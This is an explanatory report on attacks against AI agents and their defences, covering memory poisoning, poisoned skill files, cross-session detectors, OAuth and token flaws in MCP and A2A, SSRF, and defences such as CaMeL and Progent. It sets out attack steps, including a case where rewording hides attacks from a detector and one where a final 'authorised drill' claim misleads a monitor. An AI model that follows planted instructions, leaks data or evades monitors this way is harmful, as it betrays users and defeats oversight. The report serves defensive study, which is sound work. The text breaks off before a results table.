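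The researchers tested these routes on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the same model. OpenClaw saved the attacker's text in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. Saved text then influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

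HERMES saves more to memory than OpenClaw and puts its stored memory into the context window at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues used only one model, and many of their tests supplied the hostile text directly instead of through a real tool call, so the gap between the agents is more informative than the exact rates.

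Filters that check incoming text were especially bad at detecting false facts, such as a wrong address for returns, because these contain no instruction. The best of four filters caught 84% of attacks with recognisable warning signs and 43% of those without.

### One poisoned result in five memory systems

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a single poisoned tool result through five memory systems. An agent running GPT-5.6-Luna read the result in its first session, then did a series of ordinary tasks. Each task began with a fresh context window, so the attack could spread only through memory. The researchers also had another model revise the attacker's text to suit each memory system, and ran separate tests in which the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations.

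| Memory system | Saved the original text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected by the revised text | Later tasks affected when memory was already well filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
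| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

Mem0 saved the text less often, probably because it extracts facts from a session and drops the rest. Graphiti usually saved the text but returned only short facts from its store, which could omit the attack.

The attack was weaker when the memory held many other entries, because the poisoned entry had to compete with them. The tests in the last column also mixed four kinds of work, which accounts for some of the drop. Even so, the attack affected at least one later task in 45% of runs in Memora, which may be enough for an attacker who wants to misdirect a single payment.

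Poisoned entries can also multiply, because an agent that acts on one may save a record of what it did that contains the same instruction. With the revised text in A-MEM, 63% of the later tasks that retrieved the attack retrieved at least one of these newer entries, so deleting the original would often have left the attack in place.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), the attacker's text entered memory 98% of the time on average, and later activated 60% of the time. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found corruption rates of 55% to 67%. Text from tool results and other agents corrupted memory more often than text from users. This is a concern for systems that use MCP and A2A, which carry such text. The rates in these studies come from different memory designs and tests, so they can't be ranked against each other.

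Many well-known benchmarks miss attacks that span several sessions. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) points out that AgentDojo, InjecAgent and others mostly test prompt injection within a single session.

An attacker can mislead an agent by restoring an old version of its memory, even when everything in that version is genuine. *ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose stored instructions first allow an outside review service and later ban it for confidential work. An attacker with access to the agent's storage restores the earlier instructions. In all ten trials, the unprotected agent then sent confidential code to the banned service. A content filter would find nothing malicious in the old instructions, because they were legitimate when the company wrote them.

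### Files that outlast the conversation

Ordinary files can carry an attack from one session to the next too. Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, studied this in October 2026 with agent skills, which are packages of instructions, code and other files that an agent loads for a particular job. In their main example, the attacker controls two skills:

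1. The user asks the agent to summarise customer support records. The first skill makes the agent add a request for an extra upload to the summary file.
2. The user starts a new session. The agent no longer has the earlier conversation, but the file is still there.
3. The user asks the agent to submit the summary to the support portal. The second skill tells the agent to carry out any pending actions in the file.
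4. The agent submits the summary as asked and sends a copy to the attacker.

The researchers built 270 attacks of three kinds and ran each against seven models. Between the two sessions, they always cleared the conversation but kept the files.

| What the file carries | Example | Attack success rate | Success by the planned route |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | A request for an extra upload | 66.3% | 49.5% |
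| Data the user didn't authorise for the later task | Private records in a package for a contractor | 59.5% | 40.0% |
| False information | An unsolved problem marked as resolved, which the agent repeats to customers | 68.3% | 61.0% |

The last column leaves out attacks that reached their goal by another route, such as doing the harm in the first session. Attacks that used false information followed the planned route most often, possibly because they don't require the agent to accept a suspicious instruction.

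In 53% of all runs, the agent completed the user's task and the attacker also succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 46.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 77.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude Haiku 4.5 also completed the fewest tasks, so it may have avoided some attacks by failing to do the work.

Liao and colleagues gave the attacker a large advantage, since the second skill includes instructions for using the poisoned file. The file would probably do less harm if the second skill were benign. Still, clearing the conversation isn't enough to remove the attack.

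### Detecting attacks across sessions

In April 2026, Azarafrooz released CSTM-Bench, a benchmark for detectors that look for attacks across sessions. It has 54 scenarios, each with a written policy for what the agent may do. In 26 of them, an attack is spread among ordinary sessions. Another 14 contain only ordinary work, and the last 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of approvals followed by one more request.

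Each attack began with a handwritten plan. A language model wrote each session from a short brief, without seeing the other sessions. Software then surrounded the users' messages with realistic text, such as documents and old chats, and mixed the attack sessions with harmless ones.

A second version of the benchmark made the attacks harder to spot. Whenever a detector flagged a session in an attack scenario, Claude Opus 4.7 reworded the session, up to six times, until the detector stopped flagging it. The rewording had to keep details such as web addresses, file paths and tool names, which could still link the sessions.

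Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. One read each session separately. Another read the full log of all sessions. The third read up to 50 messages that software chose mainly for how unusual they were.

| What the detector read | Original attacks found | Reworded attacks found | False alarms on ordinary work | False alarms on work that resembles an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
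| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The detector that checks sessions separately found all the original attacks, though with many false alarms. The reworded attacks show that this method can miss attacks, because 12 of them were fully disguised, with no session that the detector would flag. Azarafrooz gives this number as 14 in one place, but the results fit 12.

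The detector that read the full log found only 5 of those 12 attacks, and it missed 6 others that the session-by-session detector caught. The longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window, so the detector had all the evidence but failed to pick it out from the harmless messages.

The detector given the selection of 50 messages did best on the reworded attacks. It caught seven that the full-log detector missed, and missed one that the full-log detector caught. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. The result is promising but not firm, and it comes from one family of models and made-up conversations. Five of the 26 attacks got past all three detectors.

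False alarms would be a serious burden in practice. Suppose the shop checks 10,000 customers' records, and 10 of those records contain an attack while 500 others are harmless but resemble one. At the 50-message detector's rates, the shop would find about 7 of the attacks and wrongly suspect about 107 honest customers.

A detector that runs after every message also needs more computation if the messages it selects keep changing, because model providers can reuse earlier computation only up to the first change in the prompt. In the original scenarios, only about 44% of the selected messages stayed in place from one check to the next.

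Combining sessions also gives attackers a new way to target the detector. They can write fragments that look harmless separately but form an instruction to the detector when it reads them together. They can also add a final session claiming that everything before it was an authorised drill, a claim the detector cannot verify from the conversation alone.

### Whether the stateless revision of MCP helps

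The July 2026 revision of MCP does little to stop these attacks. It removes protocol sessions, but a planted instruction can persist in many other places. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate describes the design as "Stateless protocol, stateful applications", and these attacks use the state that applications keep.

| Where an attack can wait | What removing protocol sessions changes |
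|---|---|
| Data tied to an MCP session | The protocol no longer provides this hiding place |
| Data behind a state handle | Nothing, as long as the server keeps the data |
| The host's conversation history | Nothing |
| The host's memory | Nothing |
| Files and database records, such as a delivery note | Nothing |
| A remote agent's memory | Nothing, because MCP doesn't govern it |

Before the revision, two chats that shared an MCP session could influence each other through hidden data on the server. That can no longer happen through the protocol. The handles that replaced sessions also appear in the shop's log, but this helps only if a person or a detector reviews the calls together.

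MCP allows servers to keep history and use AI models, although typical servers do neither. For that reason, Palo Alto Networks argued in 2025 that session smuggling isn't possible in MCP. But a malicious server can run a model, store the information it gathers under a state handle and put a new instruction in each tool result. Under the July revision, it can also answer a call with one request for input after another. The host still controls whether those requests reach the user or its model, so a carefully built host has a chance to stop the exchange.

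### When another company holds part of the record

With MCP, the shop can at least check its own log of every call. With A2A, it may not be able to see some of the relevant history. For example, a false account number might enter the billing agent's memory on Monday through one of that agent's own tools, and on Friday the billing agent might ask the shop's assistant to confirm the number for a refund.

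The shop's log contains only Friday's question, which looks routine. The shop can't read the billing agent's memory, so it can't find out where the number came from. The billing company could investigate, but it can't see the customer's chat, where the correct number may be.

The same division can defeat a detector that adds up scores. Suppose two of the five fragments from the earlier example go to the shop, two to the billing company and one to the card processor. The companies' totals are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so none of them raises an alarm, although the fragments add up to 1.0. To combine their scores, the companies would need a shared identifier for the job and an agreement about what customer data they may exchange.

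## Whose authority a request carries

An injected instruction becomes serious when the assistant that follows it holds credentials. If the assistant's login lets it read any order and request refunds, the calls it makes for an attacker will pass the services' login checks.

### Tokens, scopes and audience

The credential is usually an access token, a string that the client attaches to every request. MCP follows OAuth 2.1, a draft standard that lets a program act for a person without learning that person's password. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, sets out its four roles, which would look like this if customers logged in to the order server individually:

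| OAuth role | In the shop | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Resource owner | The customer | Agrees to let the assistant see the orders |
| Client | The assistant | Obtains a token and attaches it to each call |
| Authorization server | The shop's login service | Checks the customer's login and issues the token |
| Resource server | The order server | Checks the token and runs the call |

Two properties limit what a token can do. Its scopes are the actions it permits, such as reading orders, and its audience is the service it is meant for. Under the July 2026 revision, the assistant gets a token like this:

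1. The assistant calls the order server without a token. The server refuses and points to a document that names its login service.
2. The assistant sends the customer's browser to the login service. The request includes a `resource` parameter that names the order server, and a hash of a random secret.
3. The customer signs in and approves. The login service sends the browser back with an authorization code.
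4. The assistant exchanges the code and the secret for a token. Someone who intercepted only the code couldn't do this. OAuth calls this protection PKCE.
5. The order server checks on every call that the token is valid and was issued for it.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes an attack using a similar credential, the session token. Mittwald, a German web host, ran an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their accounts. An attacker exploited a flaw in the server to read customers' session tokens and compromised 56 customer projects without needing a password.

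MCP had no authorization rules at launch. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) dates the OAuth framework to March 2025 and the `resource` parameter to June 2025. Authorization is still optional, and local servers take their credentials from the computer they run on.

Software can also get the authentication check wrong. The model gateway LiteLLM had a fallback in its MCP endpoint that substituted an empty authentication object for a real one, according to Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026). On 2 September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

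A client should start with few scopes and request more when a call needs them. If the assistant has permission only to read orders and tries to open a return, the server replies with an error naming the missing scope, and the assistant asks the customer to approve it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the new request should also include the scopes the client requested before, so that it doesn't lose them. The assistant's permissions therefore tend to grow during a long job, and an attacker who plants an instruction near the end can use all of them.

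### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using legitimate powers the attacker lacks. The assistant, which is authorized to issue refunds, becomes a confused deputy when an attacker without that authority uses a delivery note to make it refund the wrong order.

A confused deputy doesn't have to contain a language model. The MCP security guide describes one in proxy servers, which connect AI applications to another company's service. Imagine that the shop's manager uses a proxy to reach an online accounting service. The accounting service knows the proxy by a single client ID, whichever AI application is behind it. The attack goes like this:

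1. The manager logs in through the proxy and approves access. The accounting company's login service saves a cookie in the manager's browser to record the approval.
2. The attacker registers a program with the proxy as a new client and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker sends the manager a link that starts a login for this program.
4. The manager clicks the link. The login service recognises the proxy's ID, finds the cookie and skips the approval screen.
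5. The proxy receives the accounting company's code and exchanges it for a token. It then creates a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's return address.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token to the proxy, and can now use the accounting service as the manager.

PKCE doesn't help here because the attacker's program started the login and has the secret. The cookie is the weak point because it shows that the manager trusts the proxy but not which of the proxy's clients the manager approved.

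Model Context Protocol therefore requires such a proxy to show its own approval page for each client before it contacts the other company. The page must show the client's name, the scopes and the return address. The proxy must also wait until the user approves before creating the random value that links the approval to the rest of the login. If it created the value earlier, an attacker could craft a link that skipped the page.

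### Why servers may not pass tokens on

If the order server needs stock levels from a warehouse service, the easy way to get them is to forward the token that came with the assistant's call. MCP forbids this practice, called token passthrough, and also forbids servers from accepting tokens issued for any other service.

If the warehouse accepted the forwarded token, anyone who broke into the order server could replay customers' tokens at the warehouse and at any other service that accepted them. The warehouse's logs would also misattribute the order server's calls to the assistant.

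Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) bans token passthrough, so the order server cannot forward the customer's token to the warehouse and must use a separate one from the warehouse's own login service. This keeps tokens from spreading and makes a stolen customer token useless at the warehouse. But if the order server obtains the warehouse token in its own name, that token does not identify the customer, and the server must pass on the customer's identity another way.

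### Issuers and client credentials

An AI application may use dozens of MCP servers with different login services, and an attacker may run one of those services. In a mix-up attack, the attacker tricks the client into sending that service a code that a legitimate one issued.

The July 2026 revision requires clients to check where a code came from. Before opening the browser, the client records the issuer, which is the expected login service's identifier. The login service should put its own identifier in the reply's `iss` field, and the client must compare the two character by character before it sends the code anywhere. The client rejects the reply if the identifiers differ, or if the service advertised that it would send `iss` but left it out. If the service neither advertised the field nor sent it, the client carries on, so replies from older login services can still go unchecked. The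 maintainers expect to make the field mandatory in a later revision.

Clients must also store their own credentials, such as a client secret, under the issuer that gave them out, and never use them with another. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) shows why. In affected versions of the official Python kit, a theft could go like this:

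1. An application connects to a malicious MCP server and looks up its login service.
2. The server returns details that name the user's real login service but give the attacker's address for exchanging codes.
3. The user sees the genuine login page and approves.
4. The application sends the authorization code, the PKCE secret and its client secret to the attacker.
5. The attacker presents them to the real login service and receives a valid token.

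Comparing `iss` wouldn't have stopped this version of the attack, because the code came from the real login service. The client also has to verify the login service's details before trusting them. The kit's developers released issuer checks on 7 September, about six weeks after the new revision. For two login methods that run without a person, developers using the kit must both upgrade and state which issuer the credentials belong to.

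The revision also changes how an unfamiliar client identifies itself. It deprecates dynamic registration, the method used in step 2 of the proxy attack, in favour of a web address that serves as the client's ID and points to a description of the client. The login service no longer has to store a record for each new client. But an attacker can publish a description too, so a proxy still needs its own approval page.

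Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of these ideas is new to OAuth. They matter more in MCP because one client deals with many servers and login services that have no prior relationship.

### Server-side request forgery

A server can also be a confused deputy without any token, because its place on the network gives it access that outsiders lack. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker chooses.

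For example, the order server might have a tool that downloads a customer's photo of the broken kettle from a web address. An attacker uses a hostile instruction to get the model to give the tool the address of an internal system. The order server is behind the shop's firewall, so its request gets through, and the reply may come back to the model as a tool result. Cloud providers also run an internal service that gives credentials to programs on a rented machine. If the photo tool can reach that service, the attacker may get a token that gives access to much more than one system.

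Stanciuc reported in October 2026 that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had fixed server-side request forgery (SSRF) in their MCP servers (*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*). An independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, had reported all five flaws.

Google's flaw was in a toolbox that connects agents to databases. NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, says the toolbox cleaned up the caller's input but then followed redirects without checking where they led. An attacker or "a malicious data-driven prompt" could trigger it, and Google rated its severity 8.0 out of 10. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content, one that checked the address against a list of permitted sites and another that fetched any address it received.

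Mohiuddin predicted in May that unrelated teams would keep making this mistake, and takes the five fixes as confirmation. The fixes do show that the flaw isn't limited to one company's code. But Mohiuddin was looking for it, and five cases can't show what share of MCP servers have it.

The researcher's own technical account is Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*. It explains two ways around a simple check of the address:

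- **Redirects.** The tool checks a harmless address, which then sends it on to an internal one.
- **DNS rebinding.** A domain name leads to a public machine when the server checks it and to an internal machine when the server connects.

The server should therefore check the numerical address when it connects, and again after every redirect. Syed also recommends blocking the server's access to internal systems at the network level, which still works if the program's own check fails. Syed's text was an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), due to expire on 3 December 2026, and isn't a standard. One of its rules is already out of date because it requires servers to refuse tool calls before a handshake that MCP has removed.

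A malicious MCP server can also use SSRF against a client by giving it internal addresses to fetch while the client is looking up a login service. The new form of client ID creates a similar risk for login services, which now have to fetch a web address that a stranger supplies.

### The refund across two agents

Syed's draft uses the term "protocol pivoting" for the spread of an injected instruction from MCP into A2A, where it benefits from the trust other agents place in the first agent. The draft does not test this, but the refund example shows how it could happen.

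A customer logs in to a shop and requests a refund. The shop's assistant logs in to the billing agent with the shop's credential, and the billing agent logs in to the card processor's agent with the billing company's credential. Every connection is authenticated, but the processor's agent can verify only that the billing company sent the request. A2A has no standard field for identifying which customer, or even which shop, the refund is for. The companies can put a name in the message, but the processor's agent would have to trust the billing agent to supply the right one.

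Lotfi and colleagues call this multi-hop identity loss, and count it among A2ABreak's two most severe findings. If an attacker controls the billing agent, it can lead to credential theft:

1. The processor's agent needs access to the customer's bank account and moves its task to auth-required.
2. The billing agent passes the request to the assistant, which passes it to the customer.
3. The customer sees a request that appears to come from the shop. Nothing in the protocol shows which agent needs the access, or how many companies are involved.
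4. The customer gets a credential from the bank, which can't see the chain of agents either.
5. The credential travels back through the billing agent, which keeps a copy and uses it again later.

A separate channel from the bank to the processor's agent would prevent the last step. But the bank can use one only if it knows which agent made the request, and A2A doesn't provide that information. Some systems send credentials through the agents. An A2A specification from before version 1.0 allowed a client to include credentials as data in a message, and MuleSoft documents a gateway policy that reads an access token from that data.

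AGNTCY points out that A2A 1.0 also deliberately leaves open what the customer's approval covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. A customer who means to approve one £30 refund could hand over a credential that works for months.

### Tokens that record the delegation

Lotfi and colleagues propose that each request carry a signed record of who started the job and which agents have passed it on. They suggest building it on OAuth Token Exchange, an existing standard in which a program trades one token for another that is suited to the next step. Before contacting the processor, the billing agent would swap its token for one like this:

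| Part of the token | Value for the refund | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Original user | Customer 481 | The processor's agent losing track of whose refund it is |
| Chain of agents | The shop's assistant, then the billing agent | An agent hiding its part in the request |
| Audience | The card processor | Use of the token at the bank |
| Scope | Refund up to £30 on one order | A larger refund, or one on another order |
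| Expiry | Ten minutes | Use of the token next month |
| Key | The billing agent's public key | Use by a thief who copies the token |

Anyone who obtains a bearer token can use it, but binding the token to a key restricts it to its intended holder. With DPoP, an OAuth standard, the sender signs a proof for each request with a private key, and the service checks the signature against the key named in the token. Mutual TLS provides similar protection by having both ends of the connection prove their identity.

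A malicious billing agent can use the bank's credential if the credential names the billing agent's own key. If it names the processor's key, the billing agent can carry the credential but can't use it. Lotfi and colleagues therefore want the auth-required message to identify the agent that made the request. In their machine-checked model, the existing A2A rules allow the attack, and adding this identification prevents it.

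The model doesn't specify who should issue these tokens. The shop, the billing company and the processor may all use different login services, and each would have to accept signatures from the others or from an issuer they all trust. The processor would also learn more about the shop's customers, although the token could identify a customer by a code instead of a name.

Token Exchange, DPoP and mutual TLS for OAuth are finished standards, but A2A 1.0 doesn't require agents to use them to record a chain of delegation. Lotfi and colleagues want this record to be a core field or a standard extension of A2A, and are discussing the problem with its steering committee. AGNTCY proposes giving each agent a cryptographic identity and limiting its permissions to one task. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* proposes using verifiable credentials, which are signed digital statements about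 their holder, for approvals in the middle of a task. These proposals compete, so two companies that adopt different ones may still be unable to check each other's requests.

### Three questions about a valid token

When the refund request reaches the billing agent, the billing company needs to know who sent it, whether the sender may request it, and whether the customer wanted it. These questions can have different answers:

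| What happened | Did the shop's assistant send it? | Is the request within the token's permissions? | Did the customer want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the assistant's stolen token to request £30 | No | Yes | No |
| The customer asks for £300, but the token's limit is £50 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A delivery note persuades the assistant to refund another order | Yes | Yes | No |
| The customer asks for £30 for the kettle | Yes | Yes | Yes |

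With an ordinary bearer token, the billing agent can't distinguish the requests in the first, third and fourth rows. A token tied to the assistant's key would expose the thief's request but not the one prompted by the delivery note, because the real assistant sends that one with its own key.

Narrow permissions can help with the third row. If the token covers only the kettle order, the billing agent will reject a refund for any other order. But the shop must set that limit before the model reads the delivery note. If the model can choose the order and obtain a matching token without anyone checking, the attacker's instruction will lead to a token for the wrong order.

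Asking the user for permission has a similar weakness. Dissanayaka notes that OAuth records consent once, while an agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never imagined. A request for extra scopes gives the user another chance to object, but an injected instruction can also trigger that request. If a customer waiting for a £30 refund is told only that the assistant needs permission to issue refunds, they have good reason to approve it.

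## Defences against injection and corrupted memory

A narrow token limits what an injected instruction can do, but it doesn't stop the model from following one. The shop has other defences for that, which differ mainly in whether they make an attack less likely to work or rule out particular attacks.

### Filters and model training

Many defences depend on a model learning to recognise or ignore hostile text. Besides the training and marking described in the first section, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) lists filters that remove suspected instructions, and prompts that repeat the user's request after the untrusted text.

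These defences often do well against a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can see an attempt fail, reword it and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and no wording works on some tasks, so evaluators have to measure the effect of repeated attempts.

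*BrowseSafe++* (2026) did this for seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, allowing up to 64 attempts at each task. These are the attack success rates for five of them:

| Model | Original wording | After rewording | Reworded attacks that only change the answer | Reworded attacks that change something in an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
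| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Kimi K2 looks safer than Claude Sonnet 5 on the original wording, but is about three times as easy to attack after rewording. The choice of model makes a large difference in the last column, which is the closest to a fraudulent refund.

Newer models alone don't prevent injection, because attackers can use them too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that defending models resisted attacks less well as the attacking model became more capable, up to Gemini 4 Argon. Attacks also worked better when the attacker could see the defending model's reasoning, which is a good reason not to show that reasoning to customers.

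Specialised defences are also weaker against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several on a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B. On average, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. Three defences that did well against fixed attacks (PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign) let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. An earlier paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), reported success rates above 90% against twelve published defences, according to the summary in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

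A filter can also stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. *CT0* (2026) compared guards on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while reading planted instructions. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also cut completed ordinary tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. With another guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. A fixed text pattern stopped every attack, but the tests used only two attacks, and neither changed its wording.

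Filters on a system's output protect against fewer kinds of attack than other defences, but may be more reliable against those. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), attackers typed directly into a chat and tried to make the model reveal protected text. The strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds before they failed. With a filter on the model's output, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. The shop could use such a filter to protect a password, but the filter wouldn't detect a refund to the wrong account.

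### Pinning and signing tool descriptions

Pinning blocks a rug pull by rejecting any tool whose description no longer matches the stored hash. In a test by Jin and colleagues, a server changed a tool's description after approval to make the agent hand over a confidential note. The unprotected agent leaked the note in five of ten trials, while an agent with pinned tools never leaked it.

But the hash shows only that the description hasn't changed since someone approved it. If the shop's staff missed a hostile instruction in the currency converter's first description, pinning preserves it. Signatures, including the certificates in AttestMCP, have the same limit, because a dishonest developer can sign a deceptive description. Pinning also blocks legitimate updates until someone reviews them, so a shop with twenty servers could have updates to review constantly.

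A tool description that was malicious from the start needs a different defence. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) proposes Tool-Guard, which isolates the agent's planning from poisoned descriptions. An agent with Tool-Guard used about 1.4 times as many tokens on AgentDojo as an undefended agent.

### Rules on tool calls

Ordinary software can check each tool call against a set of rules before it runs. For example, a shop could forbid any refund above £50. An injected instruction may still cause the model to attempt a £500 refund, but the software will block it.

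Progent is a system of this kind. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites a revised evaluation in which Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while ordinary task completion fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks on a weaker model succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. But the researchers wrote that attack by hand, and they call the contrast with model-based defences suggestive rather than conclusive.

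A rule can use only the information available when the call arrives. Suppose the model requests a £30 refund to an account. The amount is within the limit, but the call doesn't show whether the account number came from the shop's payment records or from a delivery note that an attacker wrote.

### How CaMeL would handle the refund

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps track of where each value came from. It builds on Simon Willison's idea of splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model plans the work but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. For the broken kettle, the privileged model might write this plan:

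```
order  = lookup_order("1042")
damage = quarantined_model("Summarise the damage", order.notes)
refund(order="1042", amount=order.price, account=order.payment_account)
```

CaMeL would then work like this:

1. The privileged model writes the whole plan from the customer's request and the tool descriptions, before anyone looks up the order.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the order record. The privileged model never sees the record.
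3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The payment account gets a label for the shop's records, and the delivery note gets a label for outside text.
4. The quarantined model reads the note and writes a summary, which keeps the note's label.
5. Before the refund, the interpreter checks the shop's policy, which might require that the account come from the shop's payment records.
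6. If the values pass, the interpreter makes the call. Otherwise it stops.

If the note contains an instruction to refund a second order, the quarantined model may copy it into its summary, but the plan has only one refund call and the summary can't add another. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity.

The policy check covers a different attack. If the customer asks for the money to go to "the account in my delivery note", the plan has to take the account number from the note, and an attacker who altered the note could substitute another account. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, because the plan hasn't changed. The label shows that the number came from outside text, so the policy blocks the refund, even if the note is genuine.

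These protections depend on what the shop trusts. The privileged model reads tool descriptions, so a poisoned description can corrupt the plan. It also follows the customer's request, so a dishonest customer can ask for someone else's refund. The order server still has to check who owns the order. If it returns the whole record under one label, the policy can't distinguish the payment account from the note.

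Untrusted text can also affect which of the plan's existing steps are carried out. Suppose the plan issues a refund if the summary describes serious damage and otherwise asks a member of staff. An attacker can get the refund by writing a note that makes the summary describe serious damage. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. In one of the paper's attacks, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice sent a browsing agent to the attacker's website, because the plan already included a step for closing cookie notices.

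The original interpreter can also label a value as trusted when untrusted data determined it. Suppose the plan sets a refund limit of £500 if the note describes serious damage and £50 otherwise. The interpreter may label the limit as trusted even though it depends on the note. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identified this problem, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version of CaMeL inherits it.

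### What CaMeL costs

The measurements of CaMeL's effect on ordinary work vary widely:

| Source | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys* (2026) | AgentDojo | No successful attacks, but only 30.0% of ordinary tasks completed |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | AgentDojo's banking tasks, with policies on | 18 of 48 runs completed |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | 112 industrial maintenance tasks, with policies off | Task success 21.6 percentage points lower on average, and 13.4 points lower for the two strongest models |
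| Foerster and colleagues | Operating a computer through its screen, with policies off | Up to 57% of leading models' normal performance |

By contrast, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. These tests used different models, tasks and policies. The banking result suggests that strict policies cause much of the loss, since many of those tasks require the agent to act on the contents of an untrusted file. RANDORI, a rival system described in the same paper, completed about twice as many tasks with its checks always on.

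The other main drawback is that the privileged model plans before seeing any data. If the billing agent replies that the customer's card has expired, the plan can handle this only if the model anticipated it. The model must also know the format of each tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to every tool description. *AgentSys* measured CaMeL's token use at 6.09 million, compared with 2.60 million for Progent.

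FIDES, an information-flow design that Costa and colleagues described in 2025, plans one step at a time. After each tool call, its planner chooses the next action without access to the tool's output. Foerster and colleagues explain that CaMeL instead makes a complete plan in advance but has a similar limit, because neither planner can follow a list of steps written in an untrusted document. In the kettle example, FIDES wouldn't need to plan every branch in advance, but it still couldn't choose its actions based on the delivery note.

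Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen, where plans needed about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 on AgentDojo. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on a plan before it runs. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, the cost of CaMeL tended to fall with more capable models, so CaMeL may become easier to justify.

### Checking that stored context is the latest version

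ElephantAgent, the system that Jin and colleagues built, protects tool descriptions and memory between queries. It covers the agent's standing instructions, its session history and any notes or other files the user chooses to protect. It works like this:

1. The user approves the initial tools and memory. The system calculates one hash of everything it protects and records it in a ledger on separate machines.
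2. Before each query, the system calculates the hash again from the local copy and requests the latest entry from the ledger. The request includes a fresh random number, so an attacker can't replay an old answer.
3. If the hashes or step numbers differ, the system stops before the model receives anything.
4. After the query, the system records the hash of the new state in the ledger, and only then saves the state locally.

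The agent and the ledger run in trusted execution environments, which the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. A user who edits an instruction file by hand must also approve the exact change, or the next check will fail.

Jin and colleagues compared ElephantAgent with other defences in the changed-description test and in the rollback attack, in which the attacker restores an old but genuine memory. Each figure is the number of leaks in ten trials:

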